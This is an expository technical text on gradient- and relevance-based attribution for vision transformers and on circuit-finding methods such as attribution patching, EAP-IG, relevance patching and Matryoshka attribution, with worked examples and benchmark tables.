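Some methods start from the attention weights themselves. The weights of a single layer can mislead, however, because the patches have been reading from one another in all the earlier layers. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, multiplies the layers together:

Rₗ = ½(Aₗ + I)Rₗ₋₁, with R₀ = I

Aₗ is the table of attention weights in layer l, averaged over the heads. The identity matrix I stands for the residual stream. The heat map is the class token's row in the final table.

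Take two layers and two patches. In the first layer, patch 1 puts all its attention on patch 2, while patch 2 and the class token attend only to themselves. After this layer, the rule counts patch 1 as half itself and half patch 2. In the second layer, the class token gives patch 1 a weight of 0.8 and patch 2 a weight of 0.2, which the rule halves to 0.4 and 0.1. The final scores are

patch 1: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

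patch 2: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.3

The last layer's weights alone favour patch 1 by four to one, but rollout ranks patch 2 higher.

Rollout assumes that attention and the residual stream always contribute equally, and it ignores the content that the heads copy. Its map also doesn't depend on the class being explained, so if a photograph shows a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" is identical to the map for "cat".

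Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, bring in the target by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient. They discard negative products and average the rest over the heads:

Āₗ = mean over heads of ReLU(∂f/∂Aₗ × Aₗ)

Rₗ = (I + Āₗ)Rₗ₋₁

Suppose a head gives a dog patch a weight of 0.5 and a cat patch a weight of 0.3. If the gradients of the "dog" logit are 2 and −1, the products are 1.0 and −0.3, and the method keeps only the dog patch. If the gradients of the "cat" logit are −1 and 2, it keeps only the cat patch, with 0.6. Because the method discards negative products, the map can never show evidence against a class.

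An earlier method by the same researchers used LRP scores in place of the attention weights. On a plain vision transformer, this is the only difference between the two methods. Chefer and colleagues got very similar results from both in a deletion test on the text input of LXMERT, a model for images and text. In Achtibat and colleagues' deletion test on ViT-B/16, rollout scored 1.31 and the gradient-weighted version scored 2.60, so the target information helped a good deal.

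### Grid patterns and the γ-rule

Maps that go back to the pixels often show a faint grid with the spacing of the patches. Part of the cause is the patch embedding. If W is the linear map that turns the pixels xₚ of patch p into an embedding eₚ, the chain rule gives

∂f/∂xₚ = Wᵀ · ∂f/∂eₚ

Every patch uses the same W, so the gradient inside each patch is a mixture of the same learned patterns. Neighbouring patches share no pixels, and nothing makes the mixtures match at the border. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) also traces some of the grid to how attention routes information.

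Noise is a separate problem, which Achtibat and colleagues blame on gradient shattering. They reduce it by changing how LRP treats linear layers. Let zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ be what input i contributes to output j. For a positive output, the γ-rule enlarges the positive contributions before it shares out the relevance:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ + γ·max(zᵢⱼ, 0)) / Σₖ (zₖⱼ + γ·max(zₖⱼ, 0)) · Rⱼ

Suppose two inputs contribute 10 and −9, so the output is 1, and its relevance is also 1. The basic rule assigns them scores of 10 and −9, which are far larger than the output. When this happens in layer after layer, the map fills with large values of opposite sign. With γ = 1, the positive contribution counts double, so the total is 20 − 9 = 11, and the scores become 20/11 ≈ 1.8 and −9/11 ≈ −0.8, which still sum to 1. A very large γ would give 1 and 0, removing the noise but also all the opposing evidence, so the choice of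 γ is a compromise.

The effect on ViT-B/16 was large:

| Method | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 |
| CP-LRP, basic rule | 2.53 |
| KernelSHAP (2,000 runs of the model per image) | 4.71 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP, γ-rule | 6.19 |

The γ-rule added 3.53 to CP-LRP's score, while AttnLRP's more elaborate treatment of attention added only another 0.13. On this model, how ordinary linear layers were handled mattered much more than whether queries and keys received relevance. Achtibat and colleagues note that γ needs tuning on vision transformers, so the method does not work as well without it.

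Many newer vision transformers restrict attention to small windows, shift the windows between layers and merge neighbouring patches. *HiLRP* (2026) extends LRP to these models by treating attention weights as constants and applying γ-rules to linear and convolutional layers. Windows, shifts and merges only rearrange values, so ordinary backpropagation passes relevance through them exactly. The program stops if any normalisation layer still has its ordinary gradient.

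Bakish and colleagues extended AttnLRP to assign relevance to position vectors, and also tested the extension on three sizes of vision transformer. It beat AttnLRP in nine of twelve comparisons. Maps made from the position scores alone looked about as good as AttnLRP's. This may be because a position vector takes its share from the relevance of its own patch, so its score tends to be high where the patch's is high.

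### LibraGrad

Mehri and colleagues' LibraGrad corrects the gradient itself. It treats attention weights and normalisation as CP-LRP does, and activation functions and gated products as AttnLRP does. It differs from them in that any gradient-based method can use the corrected gradient.

Their preferred method, FullGrad+, computes activation × gradient for every layer, adds the products of each bias term and its gradient, and sums everything into one map. The table gives their deletion test results on a ViT-B model, averaged over four sets of images. Higher scores are better, and a random order scores 26.9.

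| Method | Ordinary gradient | With LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 37.0 | 38.1 |
| Grad-CAM variant | 44.5 | 56.8 |
| Gradient-weighted attention (Chefer and colleagues) | 53.4 | 55.2 |
| FullGrad+ | 48.1 | 62.8 |

The correction did little for gradient × input, and made it worse on a set of X-ray images (21.6, down from 25.5). The large gains came in methods that also use activations from inside the network. Correcting the products and divisions is evidently not enough to produce a good map at the input, which fits the strong effect of the γ-rule.

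In the same test AttnLRP averaged 40.6, well below gradient-weighted attention, whereas Achtibat and colleagues found AttnLRP far ahead, with 6.19 against 2.60. The tests differ in that Mehri and colleagues' figures come from removing the highest-scored parts first, while Achtibat and colleagues' combine both orders of removal. The γ setting may matter too. In Achtibat and colleagues' test, CP-LRP without the γ-rule scored 2.53, slightly below the 2.60 for gradient-weighted attention. A ranking of these methods therefore holds only for a particular test and configuration.

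### DAVE

Wróbel and colleagues begin from the observation that every layer of a vision transformer multiplies its input by something that itself depends on the input, and then adds a constant:

F(X) = L(X)X + B

In an attention layer, L(X) contains the attention weights. The product rule splits the derivative into two parts:

DF = L(X) + (DL(X))X

The first part, the effective transformation, is what the layer actually did to this input. The second measures how that transformation would change if the input changed slightly, and it can swamp the first. Take a single number and the function

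f(x) = g(x)·x, with g(x) = 0.5 + 0.01 sin(100x)

f′(x) = g(x) + x·cos(100x)

The output is always about half of x. But near x = 2 the second term of the derivative swings between about −2 and 2, so the gradient there depends almost entirely on the tiny ripple in g.

DAVE drops the second term by treating L(X) as a constant, much as CP-LRP and LibraGrad do. To remove the patch grid that remains, it rotates the image by a random angle of up to 20 degrees, adds a little noise, computes the effective transformation and rotates the result back. It repeats this 50 times, averages the results and multiplies the average by the input. Rotating back lines up the evidence for the object but leaves the patch grid at a different angle each time, so averaging blurs the grid away.

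Wróbel and colleagues checked whether the maps pointed to the labelled object in ImageNet photographs. On one measure, DAVE scored 60.2% on ViT-B/16, against 58.4% for AttnLRP, and 65.8% against 53.8% on DeiT-III, a similar model with a different training recipe. On a second measure, the share of the map inside the object's box, DAVE came first on three of four models. On ViT-B/16 it scored 78.6%, below the 80.8% of the earlier method by Chefer and colleagues. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scored pixels first, the model's output changed least with DAVE, so the pixels it ranked low did matter little.

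The comparison left out LibraGrad, so it does not show how much the rotations add to the shared first step. The rotations also make the map describe an average over altered images, as in SmoothGrad, so a feature that the model uses only when the image is exactly upright would partly disappear. The method takes about 50 times as much computation as a single backward pass.

### Do rankings carry over from convolutional networks?

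The most direct evidence comes from Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), who ran 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers with the same 1,000 photographs in *Does Explainability Transfer?*. One classifier, ResNet-50, was convolutional. The others were ViT-B/16 and six newer designs, including Swin-B, which restricts attention to windows, and two sizes of EfficientViT, which replaces softmax attention with a linear form that needs less computation.

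The table gives two measures of localisation. The first is whether the map's highest point lies inside a box around the object. The second is the share of the map's total that lies inside the object's exact outline.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.66 / 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
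| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
| Random map | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 |

The first measure is easy to satisfy because the boxes are large and usually central. Grad-CAM gets a perfect score on Swin-B, although only half of the map's total value is on the object. Still, Grad-CAM does well on ViT-B/16 and badly on EfficientViT by both measures.

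Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods on each classifier by the first measure and correlated the rankings. The average correlation was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. A method's rank on one classifier is therefore only a weak guide to its rank on another. Some of the disagreement may be due to the measure, since eight of the eleven methods that run on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92 on that classifier, and tiny differences decided their order. The classifiers also range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so their size, as well as the design of their attention layers, could contribute to the disagreement.

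The small change that Grad-CAM++ makes to Grad-CAM's formula can matter more on a transformer. It replaces Grad-CAM's plain average with weights that contain a ratio of second and third derivatives, and the denominator can come close to zero. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much each map changed when they altered the image slightly. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.18 on ViT-B/16, where lower is more stable. When they repeated the test on 100 images, the median for ViT-B/16 was 2.0, but one image reached 523. Plain Grad-CAM's average on that model fell from 1.94 to 0.27 in the repeat, which used a different implementation, so a method's measured stability can depend on the code.

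Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, at 0.09, but its map was nearly flat. The map's highest point was inside the box 64% of the time, hardly more often than a random point.

None of this shows that a map agrees with the model, because a classifier may use the background as well as the object. The benchmark's two tests of faithfulness were inconclusive. The first correlates a map's scores with the effect of removing random sets of pixels. The average correlations all lay between −0.07 and 0.09, while results for single images typically varied by more than 0.2, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). On the second test, Grad-CAM scored 0.23 with ResNet-50, 0.01 with ViT-B/16 and −0.09 with another transformer. The differences between methods on this test narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

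AttnLRP also did poorly on the second test, scoring −0.03 on ViT-B/16. But the version Nishankar and colleagues describe uses the basic ε-rule in the linear layers, while Achtibat and colleagues recommend the γ-rule for this kind of model, so the benchmark does not contradict Achtibat and colleagues' deletion results. Those results, together with Mehri and colleagues', remain the better evidence that some heat maps for vision transformers reflect what the model uses.

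### A patch's score and its place in the image

A heat map invites the reader to take a bright patch as a statement about the pixels underneath. For scores from inside a transformer, this can be wrong even if the scores are exact. Let two patches hold the numbers x₁ and x₂, and suppose one layer mixes them before the classifier reads the result:

h₁ = ½x₁ + ½x₂

h₂ = x₂

f = h₁

If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2, then h₁ = 1 and the output is 1. Gradient × activation after the mixing assigns the whole score to position 1, while gradient × input before the mixing assigns it to patch 2. Both attributions are correct, but only the second refers to the image, so a heat map made from the first would highlight patch 1, which is empty.

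Attention can mix any two patches in any layer, so the risk that a position no longer represents its original patch grows with depth. The residual stream reduces this risk by carrying each patch's own content forward. This probably explains why Grad-CAM still puts 56% of its map on the object in ViT-B/16, compared with 18% for a random map. The correspondence between positions and patches seems much weaker in EfficientViT. Grad-CAM runs easily on the 7 × 7 grid in its last layer, but Nishankar and colleagues found that activity was spread much more evenly over the grid than in Swin-B. They suggest that this is because linear attention lets every location draw on the whole image.

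The methods differ in how they handle the mixing. LRP and DAVE trace it back to the input, so their scores refer to patches or pixels. Rollout also traces it back, but only through the attention weights. Grad-CAM takes the vectors at one layer and assigns each to the patch where it started, and FullGrad+ adds up maps from before and after the mixing. In a late-layer Grad-CAM map of a chest X-ray, a bright patch shows that the model used the vector at that position, but that vector may hold information about tissue elsewhere. Covering that patch of the X-ray and running the model again checks more directly whether the tissue there mattered.

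## How do gradients find the attention heads, neurons and connections behind a behaviour?

Backpropagation computes a gradient for every value inside a network as well as for its inputs, so the method that scores words and pixels can also score an attention head, a neuron or the connection between two components. Researchers use these scores to look for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that account for one behaviour of a model, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Ablation can test each component or connection directly, but it needs a separate run of the model for each one, and a large model has too many to test this way.

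### Conductance and knowledge neurons

Dhamdhere and colleagues extended integrated gradients to hidden units in 2018. Their measure, conductance, moves the input in a straight line from a baseline to its actual value and follows the activation y of one hidden unit along the way:

C(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα

Conductance multiplies how strongly the target depends on a unit by how fast the unit changes as the input moves, and adds up these products along the path. If the unit's value rises from 0 to 2 and the target rises by 3 for each increase of 1, the conductance is 6. A unit that never changes along the path scores 0, however strongly the target depends on it. If all the information passes through one layer, the conductances of that layer's units add up to the total change in the target.

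In 2021, Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to search BERT for "knowledge neurons", which help the model recall facts such as a country's capital. They kept the input fixed and scaled the activation w of a single feed-forward neuron from zero to its actual value:

K(w) = w ∫₀¹ ∂p(αw)/∂w dα

Here p is the probability of the correct answer. Since only one value changes, by completeness the score equals the change in p when that neuron alone is set to zero. The search is therefore a form of ablation, and it misses neurons that can compensate for one another.

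Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, applied this search to two vision transformers with almost identical 12-layer designs. The layers with the most knowledge neurons in one model had the fewest in the other. They concluded that scoring neurons separately misses how information passes between layers. But the two models were pretrained differently, so their knowledge neurons may really be concentrated in different layers.

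Their alternative scores a chain of neurons, one per layer, by scaling them all together. The published formula multiplies each neuron's activation by the sum of all the neurons' gradients, so it does not give the chain's effect on the output. For f = w₁ + 3w₂ with activations 2 and 1, the two neurons contribute 5, but the formula gives (2 + 1) × (1 + 3) = 12.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on a different prompt, because setting the activation to zero can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives a common test case. The prompt says that Mary and John went to a store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", so a model should continue with "Mary". The counterfactual prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally",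 which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.

Researchers run the model on both prompts and save the activations. They then rerun it on the original prompt with one head's output replaced by its counterfactual value. If the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" falls, the head helped the model choose between the names. Replacing a head that does the same thing in both prompts, such as signalling that a name comes next, has no effect. The counterfactual prompt serves as a baseline.

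Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates these effects without the patched runs. Let a be a component's activation on the original prompt, ã its activation on the counterfactual prompt and z the target. A first-order approximation around a gives

z(ã) ≈ z(a) + (ã − a) · ∂z/∂a

so the fall in the target is

z(a) − z(ã) ≈ (a − ã) · ∂z/∂a

This is gradient × input, applied to a component and measured from the baseline ã. Suppose a head outputs (2, 1) on the original prompt and (0.5, 1) on the counterfactual one, and the gradient is (1.2, 0.4). The estimated fall is 1.5 × 1.2 + 0 × 0.4 = 1.8.

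For a model with 1,000 components, activation patching takes 1,002 forward passes, one for each of the two prompts and one for each component. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching uses about 1/250 of the compute that activation patching does.

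The saving is much larger if each neuron counts separately at each position in the text. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion such neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. They rank all the components by their attribution patching estimates, then run actual patching on the highest-ranked ones. This exposes any component that the estimate overrated, but an underrated component is a bigger problem because it may rank too low to be checked.

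### From components to connections

Each component in a transformer reads the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. One can therefore patch a single connection by replacing the output of component u only in the sum that component v reads. If hᵥ is that sum, the estimate becomes

E(u → v) = (aᵤ − ãᵤ) · ∂z/∂hᵥ

Edge attribution patching scores a connection by taking the dot product of the change in the sender's output and the gradient at the receiver's input. The same three passes provide these values for every connection. Suppose a head's output changes by (1, 0) between the prompts and only two later components read it. If the gradients at their inputs are (1.5, 0.2) and (−0.3, 0.8), the connections score 1.5 and −0.3. These add up to 1.2, the head's own score.

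GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 feed-forward layers, but it has 32,491 connections because every head has separate inputs for its query, key and value. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that contained only 1–2% of these connections and kept at least 85% of the model's performance. To test a circuit, they ran the model on the original prompts but gave every connection outside the circuit its counterfactual value, and they considered the circuit faithful if the model still showed the behaviour.

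Earlier work often judged a method by how many components its circuits shared with a circuit that researchers had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues show that a large overlap does not guarantee a faithful circuit. If a behaviour depends on a chain of ten connections, a circuit with only nine of them may not work at all.

### Saturation and cancellation

The estimate assumes that the target keeps changing at its initial rate all the way from a to ã. This assumption fails badly for the queries and keys of a head that attends almost entirely to one position. Suppose a head attends over two positions, and the first has an attention score 6 higher than the second. The first position's attention weight is then 0.998. If patching in the counterfactual key lowers the first score by 8, the weight falls to 0.12, a change of −0.88. The slope of the softmax at the starting point is only 0.0025, so the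 estimate is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, about 45 times too small.

Kramár and colleagues found many underrated queries and keys of this kind in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model. Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key, then multiplies the actual change in the attention weights by the gradient of the target with respect to those weights. The linear approximation therefore covers only the steps after the softmax. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

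AtP* also deals with direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel, where a modest error in one can cause a large error in the total. For example, a component might raise the target by 1.00 directly but lower it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is ten times too small.

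The remedy, GradDrop, runs one backward pass for each of the model's L layers, and each time blocks the gradient through one layer's output. It adds up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by L − 1. Suppose the component in the example belongs to a 12-layer model:

- Blocking the later layer that carries the indirect effect gives 1.00.
- Blocking the component's own layer gives 0.
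- Blocking any of the other ten layers gives 0.01, as before.

The sum is 1.10, and dividing by 11 gives 0.10. This equals the true effect only by coincidence, but the component no longer looks negligible. In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three badly underrated neurons. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which fits this explanation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

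Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured how many forward passes it took to find and check the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than the alternatives they tried, such as patching components in groups, and AtP* generally needed fewer still. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because different effects cancel in different prompts. In that case, they recommend plain attribution patching for neurons.

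These tests compare rankings, so they do not show how close the estimated effects were to the true ones. AtP* also cannot guarantee that it has found every component that matters, so Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the low-ranked components. For each component, they compare the subsets that contain it with those that don't, which gives a statistical upper limit on the size of any missed effect.

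### Large changes to the residual stream

Replacing the whole residual stream at one position changes far more than replacing one neuron does, and the next normalisation layer then makes the linear estimate unreliable. For example, replacing the earlier vector (3, 4), whose divisor is 3.54, with (5, 0) raises the first normalised entry from 0.85 to 1.41, a change of 0.57. The ordinary gradient predicts 2 × 0.181 + (−4) × (−0.136) = 0.91, which is too high because it extrapolates the divisor's initial decrease as the second entry falls. With the divisor held constant, the prediction is 2/3.54 = 0.57, which is exact here because the two vectors have the same length.

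Nanda recommended a constant divisor because the residual streams for two prompts tend to have similar lengths but may point in different directions. Kramár and colleagues thought the constant divisor would probably help but did not test it on residual streams. They suggested ordinary activation patching for whole layers, since there are few enough layers to make this practical.

### Gradients between two prompts

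Hanna and colleagues replace the single gradient with an average along a path. They move the embeddings of all the tokens in a straight line from the counterfactual prompt to the original one and compute the gradient at m points:

E(u → v) = (aᵤ − ãᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂z/∂hᵥ, evaluated at the k-th point

This method is called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). As with inputs, the averaging counters saturation. Five points were enough, so the method takes about five times as many gradient computations as the basic version. A similar method moves each component's activation along its own path, but it needs more computation as the model gets deeper.

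Plain attribution patching cannot use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched and unpatched models' predictions as its target, because the gradient of that divergence is zero at the original prompt. Methods that use gradients along the path can, because the gradient is not zero elsewhere on it.

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for six simple tasks in GPT-2 small, including verb agreement and naming the country that a capital belongs to. The EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as the basic method's, and more faithful on many tasks. Circuits built from true activation patching scores were sometimes more faithful than either.

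### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (*RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses the attribution patching formula but takes the gradient from a modified backward pass. This pass treats normalisation, activation functions and gated feed-forward layers as AttnLRP does, but keeps the ordinary gradient for attention. The method still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

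They measured how well the estimates correlated with true activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John. In each cell, the first number is for attribution patching and the second is for relevance patching.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
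| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

Relevance patching's scores correlated better with the true effects than attribution patching's did in 23 of 24 comparisons across eight models. The exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. The difference was greatest in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 large, where attribution patching's scores had almost no correlation with the true effects (0.006). In GPT-2 small, part of attribution patching's error comes from the first feed-forward layer, which acts as an extension of the embedding. Nanda found that linear estimates of this layer's effect can be unstable.

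The results for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, are much weaker. With a correlation of 0.62, the estimates account for less than 40% of the variation in the true effects. One model and one type of sentence are not enough evidence to tell whether size is the cause. Correlation also stays the same when every estimate is multiplied by the same positive number, so even a value of 0.99 would not rule out estimates that are all twice as large as they should be.

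All the patching methods need a counterfactual prompt, which may not exist for free-form text. Layer-wise Target Propagation, by Jantsch and colleagues, does not need one. It starts with the vector whose dot product with the final residual stream gives the target token's logit, and carries this vector backwards through the layers. A component's score is the dot product of its output and the vector that reaches it. One forward and one backward pass score every component. But each score includes everything the component adds to the logit, even what it would add on any similar prompt, so it does not isolate what is specific to the behaviour.

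### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues published the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025 to compare methods for finding circuits. It has 12 combinations of model and task. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and the tasks are the Mary-and-John sentences, addition, subtraction, multiple-choice questions and two sets of science questions.

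A method ranks the connections, and the benchmark then builds circuits of ten sizes from the top of the ranking, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. Let m(p) be the average difference between the logits of the correct and the counterfactual answer when the top fraction p keeps its original activations and the rest takes counterfactual ones. The faithfulness of that circuit is

F(p) = (m(p) − m(0)) / (m(1) − m(0))

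The main score, CPR (circuit performance ratio), is the area under the faithfulness curve F as p goes from 0.001 to 1. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model and −2 when every connection takes its counterfactual value. A circuit with a logit difference of 1 then has a faithfulness of 3/6 = 0.5. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out connections that work against the correct answer. For example, a circuit with a logit difference of 7 has a faithfulness of 9/6 = 1.5.

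Edin and colleagues entered GIM by using its modified backward pass in edge attribution patching. The table shows CPR on the public test set, both as an average over all models and tasks and for the three cases that also have a result for patching every connection individually.

| Method | Average | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
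| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| The same with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |
| Activation patching of every connection | – | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |

Basic edge attribution patching did no better than a random order on the name sentences with Qwen-2.5. More surprisingly, GIM and EAP-IG both beat true activation patching in the two Qwen-2.5 cases, even though edge attribution patching began as an estimate of it. Activation patching changes one connection and leaves the others intact, while testing a small circuit replaces nearly all the connections at once. If two connections can stand in for each other, each looks unimportant when patched alone, but a circuit that omits both may fail. Close agreement with activation patching therefore does not guarantee a good circuit.

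GIM's advantage also depends on the measure. GIM was about equal to EAP-IG on the benchmark's other score, which is best for circuits that match the full model's behaviour rather than exceed it. Edin and colleagues computed this score from the absolute sizes of the attributions, whereas CPR uses their signs. They suggest that GIM may be especially good at distinguishing connections that support the answer from those that oppose it.

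### Matryoshka attribution

Matryoshka attribution learns the ranking by training instead of computing it in one go. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give each of N components a score sᵢ, which starts at zero, and leave the model's weights alone. Each training step draws a random budget k and turns the scores into a mask:

αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c), with c chosen so that Σᵢ αᵢ = k

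Here σ is the sigmoid function. With scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2 and a budget of 2, c is 0 and the mask is 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12. The model then runs with each component's output set to αᵢ times the value it computes in this run plus (1 − αᵢ) times its value on the counterfactual prompt. Gradient descent adjusts the scores to maximise the logit difference. Because the budget keeps changing, the scores must work for both small and large circuits, and each smaller circuit is contained in the larger ones.

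The link to integrated gradients appears in the first training step. All the scores are still zero, so every mask value equals t = k/N, and the whole model runs on the same mixture of original and counterfactual activations. Each value of t is one point on a path between the two prompts. Arora and colleagues prove that, for plain gradient descent with learning rate η and many components, the average first update is approximately

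Δsᵢ = (η/6) · (IGᵢ − average IG)

IGᵢ is the component's integrated gradient, weighted by 6t(1 − t) to favour the middle of the path. Subtracting the average does not change the order, so after one step the method ranks components in the same order as this weighted integrated gradient. Later steps differ because the mask already gives some components more weight than others. The gradients then measure what a component adds to a partly formed circuit, so the method can respond to interactions that a single pass misses.

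On the benchmark's secret test set, Matryoshka attribution has an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next-best entry. It leads in every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%. The 2.13 for GIM comes from the public test set, so it can't be compared with these scores. But Arora and colleagues ran GIM, AttnLRP, integrated gradients and other methods themselves on the public test set, and Matryoshka attribution significantly outperformed all of them.

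They also compared the methods' rankings of individual components. The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as Matryoshka attribution did, but ranked feed-forward layers (MLP blocks) differently. The stronger methods, including activation patching and AttnLRP, gave rankings similar to those from Matryoshka attribution. Similarly, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that attribution patching was usually accurate for attention outputs but much less accurate for feed-forward outputs. Improvements in the backward pass may therefore matter most for scoring feed-forward layers.

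A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favour the correct answer far more strongly than the full model does, so they amplify the behaviour rather than reproduce it. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise the measure on two grounds. One is that the logit difference has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can make up for failures at others. Suppose a ranking has a faithfulness of 0.2 for circuits of up to 20% of the connections, 3 at 50% and 1 at 100%. Its CPR is about 1.5, while a ranking whose circuits all match the full model exactly gets 1.0.

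CPR also gives little weight to small circuits, which researchers most want to find. Circuits with less than 1% of the connections account for less than 1% of the range of sizes, and those with more than half account for 50% of it. Ranking connections at random gains about 0.25 because faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 between the last two sizes.

Arora and colleagues therefore propose another measure, compactness, which is the share of examples on which the circuit scores the correct answer above the counterfactual one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Matryoshka attribution has a much smaller advantage on this measure, either beating integrated gradients or scoring slightly below it, depending on the type of component. Drawing small budgets more often during training puts it ahead but lowers its CPR somewhat. Much of its large lead on the benchmark therefore seems to come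 from amplifying the logit difference, which the method also trains its scores to do.

Other evidence also suggests that the rankings reflect how the model works. In Llama-3.1 8B, rankings learned on one task often produced good circuits for related tasks. The same two attention heads, which earlier research had linked to arithmetic, ranked highly for subtraction, addition and arithmetic with months.

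### Scores for whole layers

Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, asks at which layer a model's prediction takes shape. Let p(h) be the probability of the predicted token if the final normalisation and the output layer are applied directly to a hidden state h. IG-Lens follows a path from a baseline, the average hidden state over the text, through the hidden states after successive layers. It credits each layer with the integral of the gradient over the segment that ends there. On a straight segment, this integral is just the difference between the endpoints:

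IG_L = p(h_L) − p(h_{L−1})

The scores therefore add up exactly to the total change in probability. Conductance scores account for the whole change at each layer, so adding them across layers would count it repeatedly. Despite its name, the standard version of IG-Lens needs no gradients, only readouts at successive layers.

Nguyen tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, with the answer "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." For the word "of", 0.97 of the probability was already readable at layer 12. For "anoi", the second part of "Hanoi", layers 12 and 13 together scored 0.04, and layers 14, 15 and 16 scored 0.18, 0.19 and 0.59. These numbers depend on the choice of layers, and Nguyen used only the last five, so the score for layer 12 includes everything before it.

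The readout skips the layers in between, so it shows the layer where an answer becomes readable, which may not be the layer that produced it. If an early layer retrieved "Hanoi" and stored it in a form that only later layers could read, IG-Lens would attribute nothing to the early layer. Nguyen proposes to test whether ablating the layer where a prediction appears lowers its probability more than ablating other layers, but gives no results. The test would need little compute, since patching each layer of this model at one position takes only 16 extra runs.

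## How are gradients traced through learned features?

A ranking of heads and neurons shows which parts of a model matter for a behaviour, but not what information they carry. One way to find out is to read the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) show a neuron in the language model Pythia-70M that responds positively to some tokens that start with capital letters and negatively to many other tokens in which they found no common theme. The usual explanation is superposition: a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

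### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of learned features, of which only a few are active at a time:

x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

The vector vᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i, fᵢ is the feature's activation, b is a constant and ε is the error, the part of x that the features do not reproduce. Training penalises the error and the total activation, so most features are zero on any given token. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, with 64 features for every entry of x. The errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

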